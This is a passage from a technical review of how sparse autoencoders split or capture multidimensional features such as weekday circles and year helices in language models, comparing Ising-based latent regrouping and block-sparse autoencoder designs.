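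The four-latent circle also has mixed signs. "Left" and "right" exclude each other, as do "up" and "down", so two of the six pairs are negative and $\rho$ can't exceed 1/3. With a strict threshold, this compact solution would fail the test for capture and might be mistaken for mild dilution.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove an impossibility result that applies to SAEs modelled on manifold learning, not to the ones discussed so far. In a manifold-learning design, each latent is a landmark (a point in activation space), and the reconstruction is a weighted average of a few landmarks. Such an SAE can represent a single circle by placing landmarks around it, but problems arise when two features are present at once.

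Suppose every activation is the sum of a point on one unit circle and a point on another, in perpendicular planes. Landmarks that cover these activations must each lie within some small distance $\varepsilon$ of such a sum, which puts them at least $1-\varepsilon$ away from either circle. Each landmark then represents a pair of positions, one on each circle, and no subset of landmarks describes one circle alone. If 30 landmarks are enough to cover one circle, covering the pairs takes roughly 900. Ordinary SAEs avoid this problem because they add separate contributions. In Llama, a landmark-based SAE called SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the ordinary SAEs explained at least 84%.

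### From one planted circle to 48 shapes

Engels and colleagues ran the simplest planted test, training ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points spread evenly around one circle. An SAE with two latents used both on every point. It needed no negative activations because the decoder's offset, $b_d$, moved the starting point away from the circle's centre. This is capture with exactly two latents, but it works only if the circle is always present. The decoder adds the offset to every reconstruction, so both latents would have to stay active to cancel it on an input without the circle.

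With ten latents and the same training settings, the offset stayed near zero, the directions spread around the circle, and only some latents were active at each point. Adding latents was therefore enough to change the result from capture to tiling.

Engels and colleagues then planted two circles in a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 latents. Nearly every latent still in use lay in the plane of one circle or the other. But this was an easy case that didn't test superposition, because the planes were perpendicular and each activation contained only one circle.

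Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 shapes, six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred the shapes on zero, scaled them to the same average size and placed them in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these activations, using nine values of k (the number of latents active per input) from 3 to 25.

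The 48 subspaces have about 126 dimensions in total, just under the 128 available, so the data fall slightly short of superposition by the paper's criterion. Subspaces placed at random still overlap, however.

The main measurement was a restricted variance test, which works as follows for each shape:

1. Choose the decoder direction that explains most of the shape's variance, remove what it explains, and repeat until there are $n$ directions.
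2. Run the SAE on inputs that contain the shape, and set every latent outside the chosen $n$ to zero.
3. Compare the decoder's output $\hat m$ with the shape's true contribution $m$, whose average is $\bar m$:

$$R^2_n = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert m - \hat m \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert m - \bar m \rVert^2} .$$

A score near 1 when $n$ equals the subspace dimension means that the SAE has captured the shape. Bhalla and colleagues found that the score peaked at a budget of about four active latents. They interpreted the drop at lower budgets as shattering and the drop at higher budgets as dilution.

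They also measured how many latents represented each shape and how much of it each latent covered. At low budgets, latents represented several unrelated shapes. At high budgets, many redundant latents were active at each point, and individual latents became less specific.

### Problems with the peak at four

Capture is surprising at a budget of four active latents. The shapes average about 2.6 dimensions each, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes about 10.5 active latents. A budget of four allows only one per shape on average, and with one latent active at a time, the SAE can reconstruct a circle accurately only by tiling it.

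The score may peak there because it increases with concentration as well as accuracy. When few latents are active, each carries more of the shape, so a small selection can account for more of what the SAE reconstructs. The couplings between latents separated the shapes most cleanly in a different range, at budgets of about 8 to 16, close to the 10.5 that exact reconstruction requires.

The evidence for shattering is also thin. Only one of the nine budgets, that of three active latents, lies below the peak. With four shapes present, at least one of those latents must represent more than one shape, or a shape must be left out. In the formal account of shattering, each latent instead covers its own patch of a single shape.

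The restricted test handles opposite latents poorly. Suppose an SAE represents a circle perfectly with four latents: right, up, left and down. Once the test selects "right" and removes the horizontal variance, "left" explains no further variance. The test selects "up" next, and the two latents give a score of 0.5 because each reconstructs only half of its axis. After that, the test does not favor "left" and "down" over unrelated latents, so the score can rise slowly even when the SAE has captured the shape.

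The count of latents per shape has the opposite weakness. It includes only latents active on at least 10% of the shape's points, so it would miss fine tiling. If 20 latents each covered a twentieth of a circle, none of them would count.

### Why both small and large budgets can cause fragmentation

The larger planted test by Dalili and Mahdavi seems to contradict the claim that high budgets cause dilution, because 16-dimensional features spread over hundreds of latents at the smaller budget of 32 active latents, not at 64.

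The results are easier to compare if we divide each budget by the number of active latents needed for exact reconstruction, which is the total subspace dimension of the features present. In Dalili and Mahdavi's planted data, four features of 1 to 16 dimensions each together need about 33 active latents on average, assuming the sizes are evenly represented. A budget of 64 is therefore ample, and a budget of 32 is just short.

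Spare width matters too, because an SAE can use any latents beyond two per dimension for redundant coverage.

| Planted data | Active latents needed | Active budget | Latents per planted dimension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 shapes | About 10.5 | 3 | 4 | Latents serve unrelated shapes |
| 48 shapes | About 10.5 | 8 to 16 | 4 | Couplings separate the shapes most cleanly |
| 48 shapes | About 10.5 | Up to 25 | 4 | Many redundant latents per shape |
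| 256 features | About 33 | 32 | About 2 | The largest features fragment |
| 256 features | About 33 | 64 | About 2 | About two latents per dimension |
| One noisy circle | 2 | 4 | 128 | Each latent covers a local stretch |

An SAE has to compromise if its budget of active latents is smaller than exact reconstruction needs. A budget larger than needed does no harm if the SAE has few latents to spare, but if it has many, it can activate several overlapping latents where fewer would do, which is dilution. Bhalla and colleagues explain tiling with a similar point about width. They say that once a shape has more latents than dimensions, nothing forces the SAE to reuse the same ones everywhere.

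This account fits all the results above from planted data, but nobody has varied budget and width together on the same data. The two papers also count latents differently. Dalili and Mahdavi count the latents that supply 90% of the SAE's contribution within a feature's subspace, which leaves out many weakly active latents that Bhalla and colleagues would include.

*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study of the 48 shapes, places dilution conceptually between shattering and capture. That order makes sense in terms of how much the active sets overlap. In the planted test, however, dilution comes after capture as the budget rises, so finding dilution in a real model doesn't mean that a larger budget would help.

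### Nine kinds of shape in Llama

For the real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the L1 versions had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. Of the 25 SAEs they list, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance, the cut-off for the main analysis.

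To find shapes in the activations, they varied one quantity at a time in short prompts, such as "They are 30 years old", and recorded the activation at the last token. The nine sets of prompts covered colours, temperatures, ages, places, days, years, formality, sentence length and political bias. Plots showed a circle for days, a helix for years and a curved bowl for colours.

They then applied the restricted variance test. Averaged over shapes and SAEs, the variance explained kept rising as they added latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of each shape's subspace. Each added latent rebuilt a local region of the shape. They concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime. They describe this regime as one in which a shape often has ten times as many latents as dimensions.

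The late plateau is good evidence against capture by $k$ latents, but weaker evidence against capture by slightly more. Ordinary SAEs may need up to $2k$ latents to capture the subspace, and the test can overlook latents that point in opposite directions. The true subspace dimension is also uncertain in a real model, since a weekday ring with higher harmonics can fill six dimensions instead of two.

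If the explanation from the planted data is right and surplus budget causes dilution, SAEs with 64 active latents should need fewer latents per shape than those with 256. Bhalla and colleagues trained both but reported only a single curve that averages them, so their published results can't be used to test this. Nobody knows how many features a typical Llama activation contains, so even a budget of 256 might be too small for exact reconstruction.

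### Latents for years, days and temperatures

To see what individual latents respond to, Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of the ten most important latents in each SAE against position on a shape. Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. The best-known examples come from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each active when an animal is in one part of its surroundings and that together cover the whole area.

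Sparse autoencoders had produced similar patterns before. In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) trained autoencoders on images from a virtual arena. Most units in the sparse versions responded in only one or two places, and their responses to images overlapped little. Without a sparsity term, many units responded almost everywhere, although a linear decoder could recover position equally well from both versions. When Amil and colleagues trained on sounds in which some frequencies were more common, the units clustered around those frequencies. But their sparsity term directly penalises units for being active together, so it favours separate patches more strongly than TopK or L1 does.

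In Llama, the tuning curves were smooth and overlapping. Most SAEs represented years with latents that responded to the units digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, alongside latents that carried information about the decade.

A units-digit latent responds to years spread along the whole curve, such as 1907, 1917 and 1927, so it doesn't fit the usual picture of tiling. It may instead represent a separate feature. The prompts covered 199 years, so digit and decade were almost independent. If Llama represents them in different subspaces, they would count as two features under the definition Engels and colleagues proposed, and the SAE would be right to separate them. The position of the recording probably matters too, because Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits. "1987" becomes "198" and "7", so the last token is the units digit.

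For weekdays, Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent was strongest at each point. In every type of SAE, different latents were strongest around different days.

That selectivity may be appropriate if the days are seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues concluded. But they also found large shifts of the whole ring in ordinary text. Before they corrected for context, a weekday's activations were scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, compared with a distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Bhalla and colleagues based their map on a single prompt template, so it doesn't show whether each latent still responds to the right day after such a shift.

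Temperature looks more like capture. Goodfire describes one latent, labelled "Cold weather and its effects", that is active at one end of the range and another, for extreme heat, that is active at the other. Bhalla and colleagues classify temperature as a line, and a line that passes through zero needs two opposite latents because a latent's activation cannot be negative. These two latents alone would therefore not indicate fragmentation, though a larger set of overlapping latents would.

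### Steering with one latent

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling explains three known weaknesses of SAEs: steering with a single latent often works badly, explanations of single latents can mislead, and retraining produces different latents. Their experiments directly address only the last.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, often by adding a multiple of one latent's decoder direction. On an ideal weekday circle, adding Tuesday's direction to a Monday activation at full strength gives a point at an angle halfway between the two days and 1.8 times as far from the centre as either. Getting within five degrees of Tuesday takes about 8.3 times full strength, which puts the activation nine times as far from the centre as it should be. Removing Monday's contribution and adding Tuesday's would give the right point, but requires changing two latents.

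The calculation shows how steering with a single latent could move activations off the shape, but not how much this would harm the model's output. A moderate overshoot may do little harm, because the spokes of low sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues found continue past the ring.

Bhalla and colleagues steered the model without using latents. They averaged the activations for successive values of a quantity, interpolated between the averages and added the resulting shift to a prompt's activation. The model's answers changed smoothly, for example from "cold" to "warm". This is evidence that the model uses the shapes, but they didn't compare this method with single-latent steering.

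### Explaining one latent at a time

Researchers often ask a language model to describe the inputs that activate a latent, then check whether the description predicts the latent's activity on new inputs. Bhalla and colleagues argue that examining directions in isolation will miss their meaning or suggest a false one. They didn't test this, and some of their examples suggest a milder problem. "Cold weather" and "years ending in 7" may accurately describe what activates a latent, but they omit how that latent relates to the others on the same shape.

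A good score for such an explanation doesn't show that the latent is a natural unit of the model, either. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Some latents still received high explanation scores, even though few of them reappeared when the researchers repeated the training. This result supports caution about single-latent explanations but doesn't connect the problem to tiling.

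### Different latents from each training run

If any rotation of a tiling works equally well, two training runs should place their latents differently while covering the same shape. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE and found that their decoder directions matched poorly, but that the latents' activity on inputs from one shape matched well. The SAEs preserved similar geometry with different latents, but they also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating a training run.

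Gerasimov and colleagues isolated the effect of the random starting weights by training 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Longer training lowered the share of these unstable latents, but it levelled off at about 8%.

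Together, the unstable latents occupied a similar subspace in every run, so different runs seemed to produce different directions within it. That subspace has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, which is far too large to identify with a circle or any other single shape. The unstable latents also contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues used planted features to show that a shared subspace can cause this kind of instability. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared almost perfectly across runs, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs recovered a similar subspace. The 20 features were separate on–off directions, not positions on one circle, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every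 unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

Their measure can't detect the rotation of an evenly tiled circle. With four evenly spaced latents, any direction in the plane is within 45 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least 0.707. Every latent would therefore count as reappearing, however much the set rotated between runs. The measure is better suited to features with more dimensions. In eight dimensions, for example, a randomly rotated set of axes would usually fail to match.

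Budget affects stability as well. In TopK SAEs, the unstable share rose from 5.3% with 32 active latents to 11.8% with 80, as we would expect if larger budgets gave SAEs more redundant ways to represent the same activation. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, which in theory should tile circles, the unstable share was below 1%, although these SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately. They may have tiled few features, or they may have tiled circles in ways that the measure counts as stable. Comparing which stretch of a known circle each latent covers in different runs would distinguish these possibilities, but nobody has published that comparison.

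## Regrouping latents by when they fire

When researchers already know that a model represents weekdays or temperatures, they can prompt it with examples and see which latents respond. To find shapes nobody has thought to look for, they have to work out from the SAE alone which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing decoder directions, while Bhalla and colleagues compare when latents are active.

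Older methods for finding subspaces sort data points into groups, one for each subspace. This doesn't work for a language model's activations, because each activation is a sum of points on several shapes and doesn't belong to any single group, so regrouping methods group the latents instead.

### What decoder directions and simple counts miss

Latents that together capture one shape can point in very different directions. On the four-latent circle, the cosine similarity is 0 between "right" and "up" and −1 between "right" and "left". The threshold of 0.5 that Engels and colleagues used for Mistral 7B would put each of the four in its own cluster. Tiling causes the same problem if the tiles are far apart. A latent for cold weather and one for extreme heat may point in opposite directions, with no latents in between to link them.

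Counting how often two latents are active together avoids this problem but has others. One is that latents active on many tokens overlap with most other latents by chance. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes SAEs in which a substantial fraction of latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. A latent active on 40% of tokens will, by chance, be active on about 40% of the tokens that activate a Tuesday latent. The Monday latent may be active on none of those tokens, so a simple count would group the Tuesday latent with the dense latent instead of the Monday latent.

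Another problem is that concepts can occur together without belonging to the same multidimensional feature. For example, latents for courts and for prison sentences may both fire in legal text because the topic makes both more likely. Correlation can't distinguish this indirect link from a direct one.

For normally distributed data, statisticians remove indirect links by inverting the covariance matrix. A zero in the inverse means that two variables are independent once all the others are known. Latent activations are mostly zero and never negative, which is far from a normal distribution, so Bhalla and colleagues use the equivalent model for on–off data.

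### Fitting an Ising model to latents

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet align. Here, each latent has a state $s_i$, which is $+1$ when it is active and $-1$ when it isn't. The probability of a whole pattern of activity is

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall, and the coupling $J_{ij}$ accounts for how latents $i$ and $j$ affect each other's odds of being active. Switching latent $j$ on multiplies the odds that latent $i$ is active by $e^{4J_{ij}}$ if every other latent stays the same. A latent that is active almost everywhere therefore gets a large field but can have weak couplings.

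For their planted shapes, Bhalla and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the SAE on many inputs and recorded only which latents were active.
2. They fitted the fields and couplings by maximising the pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. The exact likelihood would require a sum over all $2^{512}$ possible patterns for an SAE with 512 latents.
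3. They chose the strength of the penalty on couplings with the extended Bayesian information criterion, which favours models with few couplings, especially when there are many to choose from. They set its adjustable parameter to 0.5.
4. They took the absolute value of every coupling and applied Louvain community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups with stronger links inside than chance would produce. Absolute values keep together latents that exclude each other as well as latents that are active together.
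5. They checked each group with PCA. If a few components account for most of the variation and the rest for little, the group may represent a low-dimensional shape.

To see the shape, they then project the model's activations onto the subspace that the group's decoder directions span. In tests on days and colours, this gave a more faithful picture than plotting the latents' values or, as Engels and colleagues had done, rebuilding activations from the group alone. This is probably because projection uses the latents only to choose a subspace, so errors in their activation values don't distort the points. However, the projection also includes any other feature that overlaps the subspace.

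### The signs for four latents on a circle

The four-latent circle shows what couplings to expect. Suppose that the circle is present on 1% of inputs, with all positions equally likely, and that each latent is active over an arc centred on its own direction. With only four latents, the couplings follow directly from the probabilities of the patterns. For "right" and "up", with the other two latents off,

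$$e^{4J} = \frac{P(\text{both})\,P(\text{neither})}{P(\text{right only})\,P(\text{up only})}.$$

| Arc on which each latent is active | Coupling between neighbours | Coupling between opposites | Average sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Negative | Negative | −1 |
| 100° | +1.0 | Negative | 1/3 |
| 170° | +2.6 | Negative | 1/3 |

With arcs of 90 degrees, no two latents are active together, so all six couplings are negative, which indicates shattering. With wider arcs, neighbouring latents overlap and their couplings become positive, as in capture, but opposite latents are still never active together. The negative couplings would be infinite without the penalty.

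Because the circle is rare, an overlap of just 10 degrees makes the neighbours' coupling positive. Most inputs activate neither latent, so when one is active, the other is much more likely to be active too. If the circle were present on more than about 36% of inputs, the coupling for 100-degree arcs would be negative. The same SAE could therefore look shattered on weekday prompts and mostly cooperative on ordinary text.

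Rarity also makes shattering hard to detect. If a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent are each active on one token in 10,000, two unrelated latents with those frequencies would fire together only about once in 100 million tokens. Finding no overlap in ten million tokens is therefore no evidence that the two exclude each other, and a penalised fit would probably set their coupling to zero. Detection is much easier in the planted data, where each shape is present in one input in 12, so unrelated latents that each cover a quarter of a shape would fire together about 430 times in a million inputs.

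### What a coupling can't rule out

The Ising model removes indirect correlations only when the common cause is among the latents, although Bhalla and colleagues say it removes them by construction. In *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables*, Nussbaum and Giesen (2019) show that unobserved variables create spurious couplings between the observed ones. If the SAE has no latent for "legal text", the couplings between the latents for courts and prison sentences can remain.

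This is difficult to fix because a shape also involves a hidden variable. The latents on a circle are coupled because they all depend on the same unobserved angle. Nussbaum and Giesen separate the effects of a few hidden variables from direct couplings, but removing all such effects would also remove the ones that reveal shapes. The PCA check helps, though a topic could also produce a group with few dimensions.

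The theorem that links a zero coupling to independence also assumes that every pattern of activity is possible. A TopK SAE rules out every pattern with more than $k$ active latents, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the SAEs in the planted test.

SAEs also have far more possible couplings than the networks in earlier uses of the model. *Ising models for networks of real neurons* describes a model fitted to 40 neurons, which have 780 possible couplings, and the model matched the recordings well. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million possible couplings.

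### Shapes recovered in planted data and in Llama

On the 48 planted shapes, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true groups at moderate budgets, but the blocks were weak at lower budgets and fragmented at higher ones. Decoding through the recovered groups reproduced all eight kinds of shape, from circles to Möbius strips, without using the labels.

Bhalla and colleagues place trained SAEs in the dilution regime. They explain that capture and shattering both produce well-defined groups, but the mixed couplings of dilution do not, so they need the PCA check. The method therefore works worst in the regime where they think it is most needed.

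Bhalla and colleagues applied the method to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and 64 active per token. It recovered three of the shapes they had already found with prompts (temperature, colours and political bias). It also produced an unexpected group that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific writing, from precise measurements to large errors. This shows that the method can suggest new hypotheses. However, they identified the new shape from how its points are arranged, and did not report a steering test of whether the model uses it. They did report such tests for temperature and colours.

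They do not report recovering a weekday shape, although they had found a weekday circle in the same layer using prompts. Weekday latents may overlap too rarely to show up clearly in the couplings.

### Comparing five measures of similarity

Bhalla and colleagues also compared five ways of measuring how closely two latents are related:

- the cosine similarity of their decoder directions
- the probability that one is active given that the other is
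- the Pearson correlation of their activation values
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often they are active together with how often chance would make them so
- the Ising coupling

One comparison of similarity measures used three latents for each of three shapes (colours, days and temperature). A good measure should give high similarity within each shape and low similarity between shapes. Ising couplings and conditional probability separated the shapes most clearly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to separate them.

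The test covered only nine latents, with nine pairs that belong together, and the researchers judged the results from plots of the similarities. It gives little reason to prefer the Ising model to the much simpler conditional probability, which did about as well. The Ising model should help most with latents that are active everywhere and with indirect links through other latents, but a hand-picked set of nine leaves out most such latents and links. That conditional probability worked also suggests that the chosen latents sometimes fired together, because latents that never do would have scored zero.

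The choice of latents may have biased the comparison against cosine similarity. If Bhalla and colleagues chose these nine latents as they did in the restricted variance test, the procedure favoured latents that point in different directions, so the low cosine similarity within each shape is partly a result of the selection.

### Why cosine clustering still found weekdays

Cosine similarity could fail in this test and still work in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B because Engels and colleagues clustered all the latents, which kept the chain of neighbours around the ring intact. A test with only three latents can break that chain. If seven evenly spaced days have one latent each, Monday's and Friday's latents have a cosine of −0.90, and each has a cosine of −0.22 with Wednesday's, but the latents for Tuesday and Thursday connect the three.

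The cone shape of GPT-2's weekday feature probably helped as well. If half of each decoder direction's squared length lies along a shared intensity direction, the cosine between neighbouring days rises from 0.62 to 0.81, and the lowest cosine between any two days rises from −0.90 to 0.05, so no two days point in opposing directions.

A shared direction should therefore help cosine clustering even when the tiling is coarse. Grouping by activity should work best where latents overlap and the shape appears often enough to give reliable counts. Engels and colleagues suggested combining the two methods by linking latents according to the higher of their cosine similarity and Jaccard similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs that activate both latents divided by the number that activate at least one. Neither Engels and colleagues nor Bhalla and colleagues report trying the combination.

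### Other ways to group latents after training

The time window also affects which latents seem to belong together. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two latents as occurring together if both were active within the same 256 tokens. They used text from 50,000 documents and an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Groups based on these counts matched groups based on decoder direction far better than chance. Of the five co-occurrence measures they tested, the phi coefficient, a correlation for on–off data, gave the closest match.

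That agreement is coarse. With two groups, one covered code and mathematics and the other covered English. These are the kind of topic-level links that Bhalla and colleagues want to remove, so the result doesn't show that grouping latents by direction and by activity gives the same answer for individual shapes. A long window might still help with weekdays. "Monday" and "Tuesday" can't occupy the same token, but they often appear in the same passage, so their latents would count as occurring together instead of excluding each other.

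Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, found groups of GPT-2 latents that fire together and map out interpretable subspaces, such as position within a web address. The groups were smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, which Clarke takes as a sign that they occur mainly in small SAEs with coarse latents. Wider SAEs may instead tile the same subspaces more finely, so that their latents overlap less. Co-occurrence counts would then miss the groups even though the shapes were still split across latents. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* also groups latents that fire together, but its "feature families" are hierarchies of related concepts, not continuous shapes.

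Another approach still groups latents by their decoder directions but doesn't require those directions to be close together. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used k-subspace clustering, which groups directions that lie near the same low-dimensional subspace. In principle, this could put "right", "up", "left" and "down" in one group. Levinson was looking for simplexes, which are triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents. A model could use a simplex to represent its uncertainty between several states. Each corner would represent certainty about one state, and points inside would represent mixtures of states.

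On a small transformer trained on five known processes, the method recovered all five, explaining 61% of the variance on average. In Gemma 2 9B, it produced 13 promising groups of 4 to 26 latents. Levinson then tested whether position in the simplex predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single latent in the group. It did for five of the 13 groups and for none of the three comparison groups made from random latents.

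The test doesn't fully support Levinson's conclusion that these five groups are more than latents tiling a shared region, because position on a tiled circle would also predict more than any one of its latents. Two of the three random groups, with 47 and 51 latents, were also much larger than any real group, which gave them more chances to include a single good predictor. The best evidence is for a group of six latents that seems to track grammatical person. It passed the prediction test, and steering along it changed the model's text as intended 42% of the time, compared with 15% to 36% for the random groups.

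Methods based on activity also depend on the set of active latents being a good summary of what the model represents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It found that controlled changes to a text's meaning didn't produce proportional changes in the set of active latents, and that overlap between these sets matched human concepts less closely than cosine similarity did. The Ising method uses the same on–off information and discards how strongly each latent is active.

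### A workaround

Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution", mainly because of mixed selectivity, where one latent responds to several different things. For example, a latent for numbers ending in 7 could be active for years, ages and temperatures. Its couplings would then link three shapes that have nothing else in common. Louvain puts each latent in only one group, so it would have to merge the shapes or leave two of them without that latent.

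Grouping latents cannot fully repair this, because the mixing happens when the SAE learns its directions. Goodfire also doubts that processing SAE directions after training is the most efficient way to find shapes. The Ising model adds computation after the SAE is trained. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, cites this extra computation when it proposes learning the groups during training instead.

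## Autoencoders that switch whole blocks on and off

A block autoencoder groups its decoder directions from the start of training so that one group can learn a whole feature, whereas regrouping starts from latents that an SAE has already learned separately. Dalili and Mahdavi built a block autoencoder for language models, the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). Fel and colleagues built three, which they call block-sparse featurizers, and used them mainly on vision models.

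The basic design splits the encoder's output into $G$ blocks of $b$ numbers each:

$$p_g = E_g x + e_g, \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{g \in T(x)} D_g\, p_g .$$

The columns of $D_g$ are the $b$ decoder directions of block $g$, and $T(x)$ is the set of $k$ blocks whose outputs $p_g$ have the greatest length, $\lVert p_g \rVert$. All values in a selected block, including negative ones, pass through unchanged, and all other blocks become zero. $k$ therefore sets the number of selected blocks, regardless of how many coordinates in each are non-zero. With $b = 1$, the design reduces to a TopK SAE whose latents can be negative.

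### One weekday in a block and in a flat SAE

Suppose the seven weekdays again lie on a circle of radius one, with Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$. One block has decoder directions pointing right and up, and its encoder computes the same two coordinates. The activation also contains an unrelated feature of strength 0.4, which a second block represents. Every other block has a length below 0.2, caused by slight overlaps between directions.

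With $k = 2$, the gate keeps the weekday block, whose output has length 1, and the block for the unrelated feature. The weekday block outputs $(0.62, 0.78)$ and reconstructs Tuesday exactly. For Wednesday, the same block outputs $(-0.22, 0.97)$, again with length 1. Only the block's two outputs change from day to day, so plotting them for many inputs shows the ring.

The flat SAE with one latent per day also reconstructs Tuesday exactly, using its Tuesday latent. The two designs differ on inputs other than the seven named days at full strength:

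- Halfway between Monday and Tuesday, both of the flat SAE's neighbouring latents have a value of 0.74. Together they point in the right direction but reach 1.33 times too far. The block reconstructs the point exactly.
- When Tuesday is present at half strength, the flat SAE's Tuesday latent stays off, because a reading of 0.5 is below the 0.62 at which it switches on. The block outputs $(0.31, 0.39)$, which still has the right direction and is long enough to pass the gate.

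The length of a block's output measures how strongly the feature is present, and the direction identifies the feature's value. The individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the block's axes and its output together leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to everything a block contributes and read positions from the resulting components.

One block can represent the weekdays whether they are seven separate states or a continuous feature, so finding them in one block doesn't show which they are. The block's outputs will bunch in seven places if the weekdays are separate states, but can fill the ring if they are continuous.

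### Older methods that work with groups

The idea of selecting variables in groups is much older than SAEs. Yuan and Lin's group lasso, from 2006, penalises the length of each group's coefficient vector in a regression, so whole groups drop out together. The statistician specifies the groups in advance, for example by putting all the answers to one survey question in the same group, but nobody can group a language model's features this way before finding them.

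Independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000, learns the groups from data, but it keeps all its directions at right angles after rescaling the data, which limits how many subspaces it can learn. GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions have room for only 128 perpendicular six-dimensional subspaces, whereas SASA uses 4,096 blocks of that size. Independent subspace analysis also combines each group's outputs into a single strength. This helps a vision model detect an edge regardless of its exact position, but it discards where the input lies within the subspace, which a block autoencoder keeps.

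Block-sparse recovery, which Eldar and Bölcskei studied in 2009, allows subspaces to overlap. It finds the few blocks from a known dictionary that make up a signal. A block autoencoder isn't given the dictionary, so it has to learn the dictionary and the selection rule at the same time.

### Four versions of the design

SASA and the three block-sparse featurizers differ in how they compute a block's output $a_g$ and in what they add to the squared error:

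| Design | Output of an active block | Added to the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| SASA | $p_g$, if among the $k$ longest | $\lambda_{\dim} \sum_g \lVert D_g E_g \rVert_*$ |
| Vanilla | $p_g$, if among the $k$ longest | Nothing |
| Grassmannian | $\gamma D_g^\top x$, if among the $k$ longest | Nothing |
| Group lasso | $\big(1 - \theta_g / \lVert p_g \rVert\big)\, p_g$, if $\lVert p_g \rVert > \theta_g$ | $\lambda \sum_g \lVert a_g \rVert$ |

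All four can also use an auxiliary loss, which trains unselected blocks or coordinates to reconstruct whatever error remains.

SASA penalises the nuclear norm of $D_g E_g$, the matrix that turns an activation into the block's contribution. The nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. The penalty pushes the least useful singular values towards zero, so a block six directions wide can end up using only two. Ordinary weight decay produces the same penalty, because the nuclear norm of $D_g E_g$ is the smallest value of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lVert D_g \rVert_F^2 + \lVert E_g \rVert_F^2)$ among all pairs of matrices with that product. Dalili and Mahdavi used 20 active blocks of six directions each for GPT-2 and 10 active blocks of eight for Mistral 7B.

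Ranking blocks by the length of their output makes sense only if the decoder's scale is fixed. Otherwise, doubling $E_g$ and halving $D_g$ would move a block up the ranking without changing its contribution. SASA gives every decoder column length one, and the vanilla design limits the total size of each $D_g$.

These constraints don't make the ranking completely fair. Suppose a block's two decoder directions have length one but are 60 degrees apart. The outputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have the same length, 1.41, but their contributions to the reconstruction have lengths of 1.73 and 1. The gate can therefore rank some positions on a shape above others that contribute just as much. The Grassmannian design avoids this by keeping the directions within each block at right angles, so the output and the contribution have the same length. Training restores the right angles every 20 steps. The encoder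 is the decoder's transpose multiplied by a single learned number, $\gamma$, shared by all blocks.

The group-lasso design shortens each block's output by a threshold $\theta_g$ and switches the block off if nothing remains. With a threshold of 0.1, a ring of radius one becomes a ring of radius 0.9, and every angle stays the same. Applying the same threshold to each coordinate separately would distort the ring, because every point within about six degrees of an axis would move onto that axis. The number of active blocks isn't fixed in this design, so Fel and colleagues apply the penalty only when that number exceeds a target.

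The group-lasso penalty also removes the incentive an L1 penalty creates to tile the ring with extra latents. It depends on the length of a block's output, which is the same at every point on the ring, so adding a diagonal direction no longer lowers the penalty at any point.

### From a prior on features to a count of blocks

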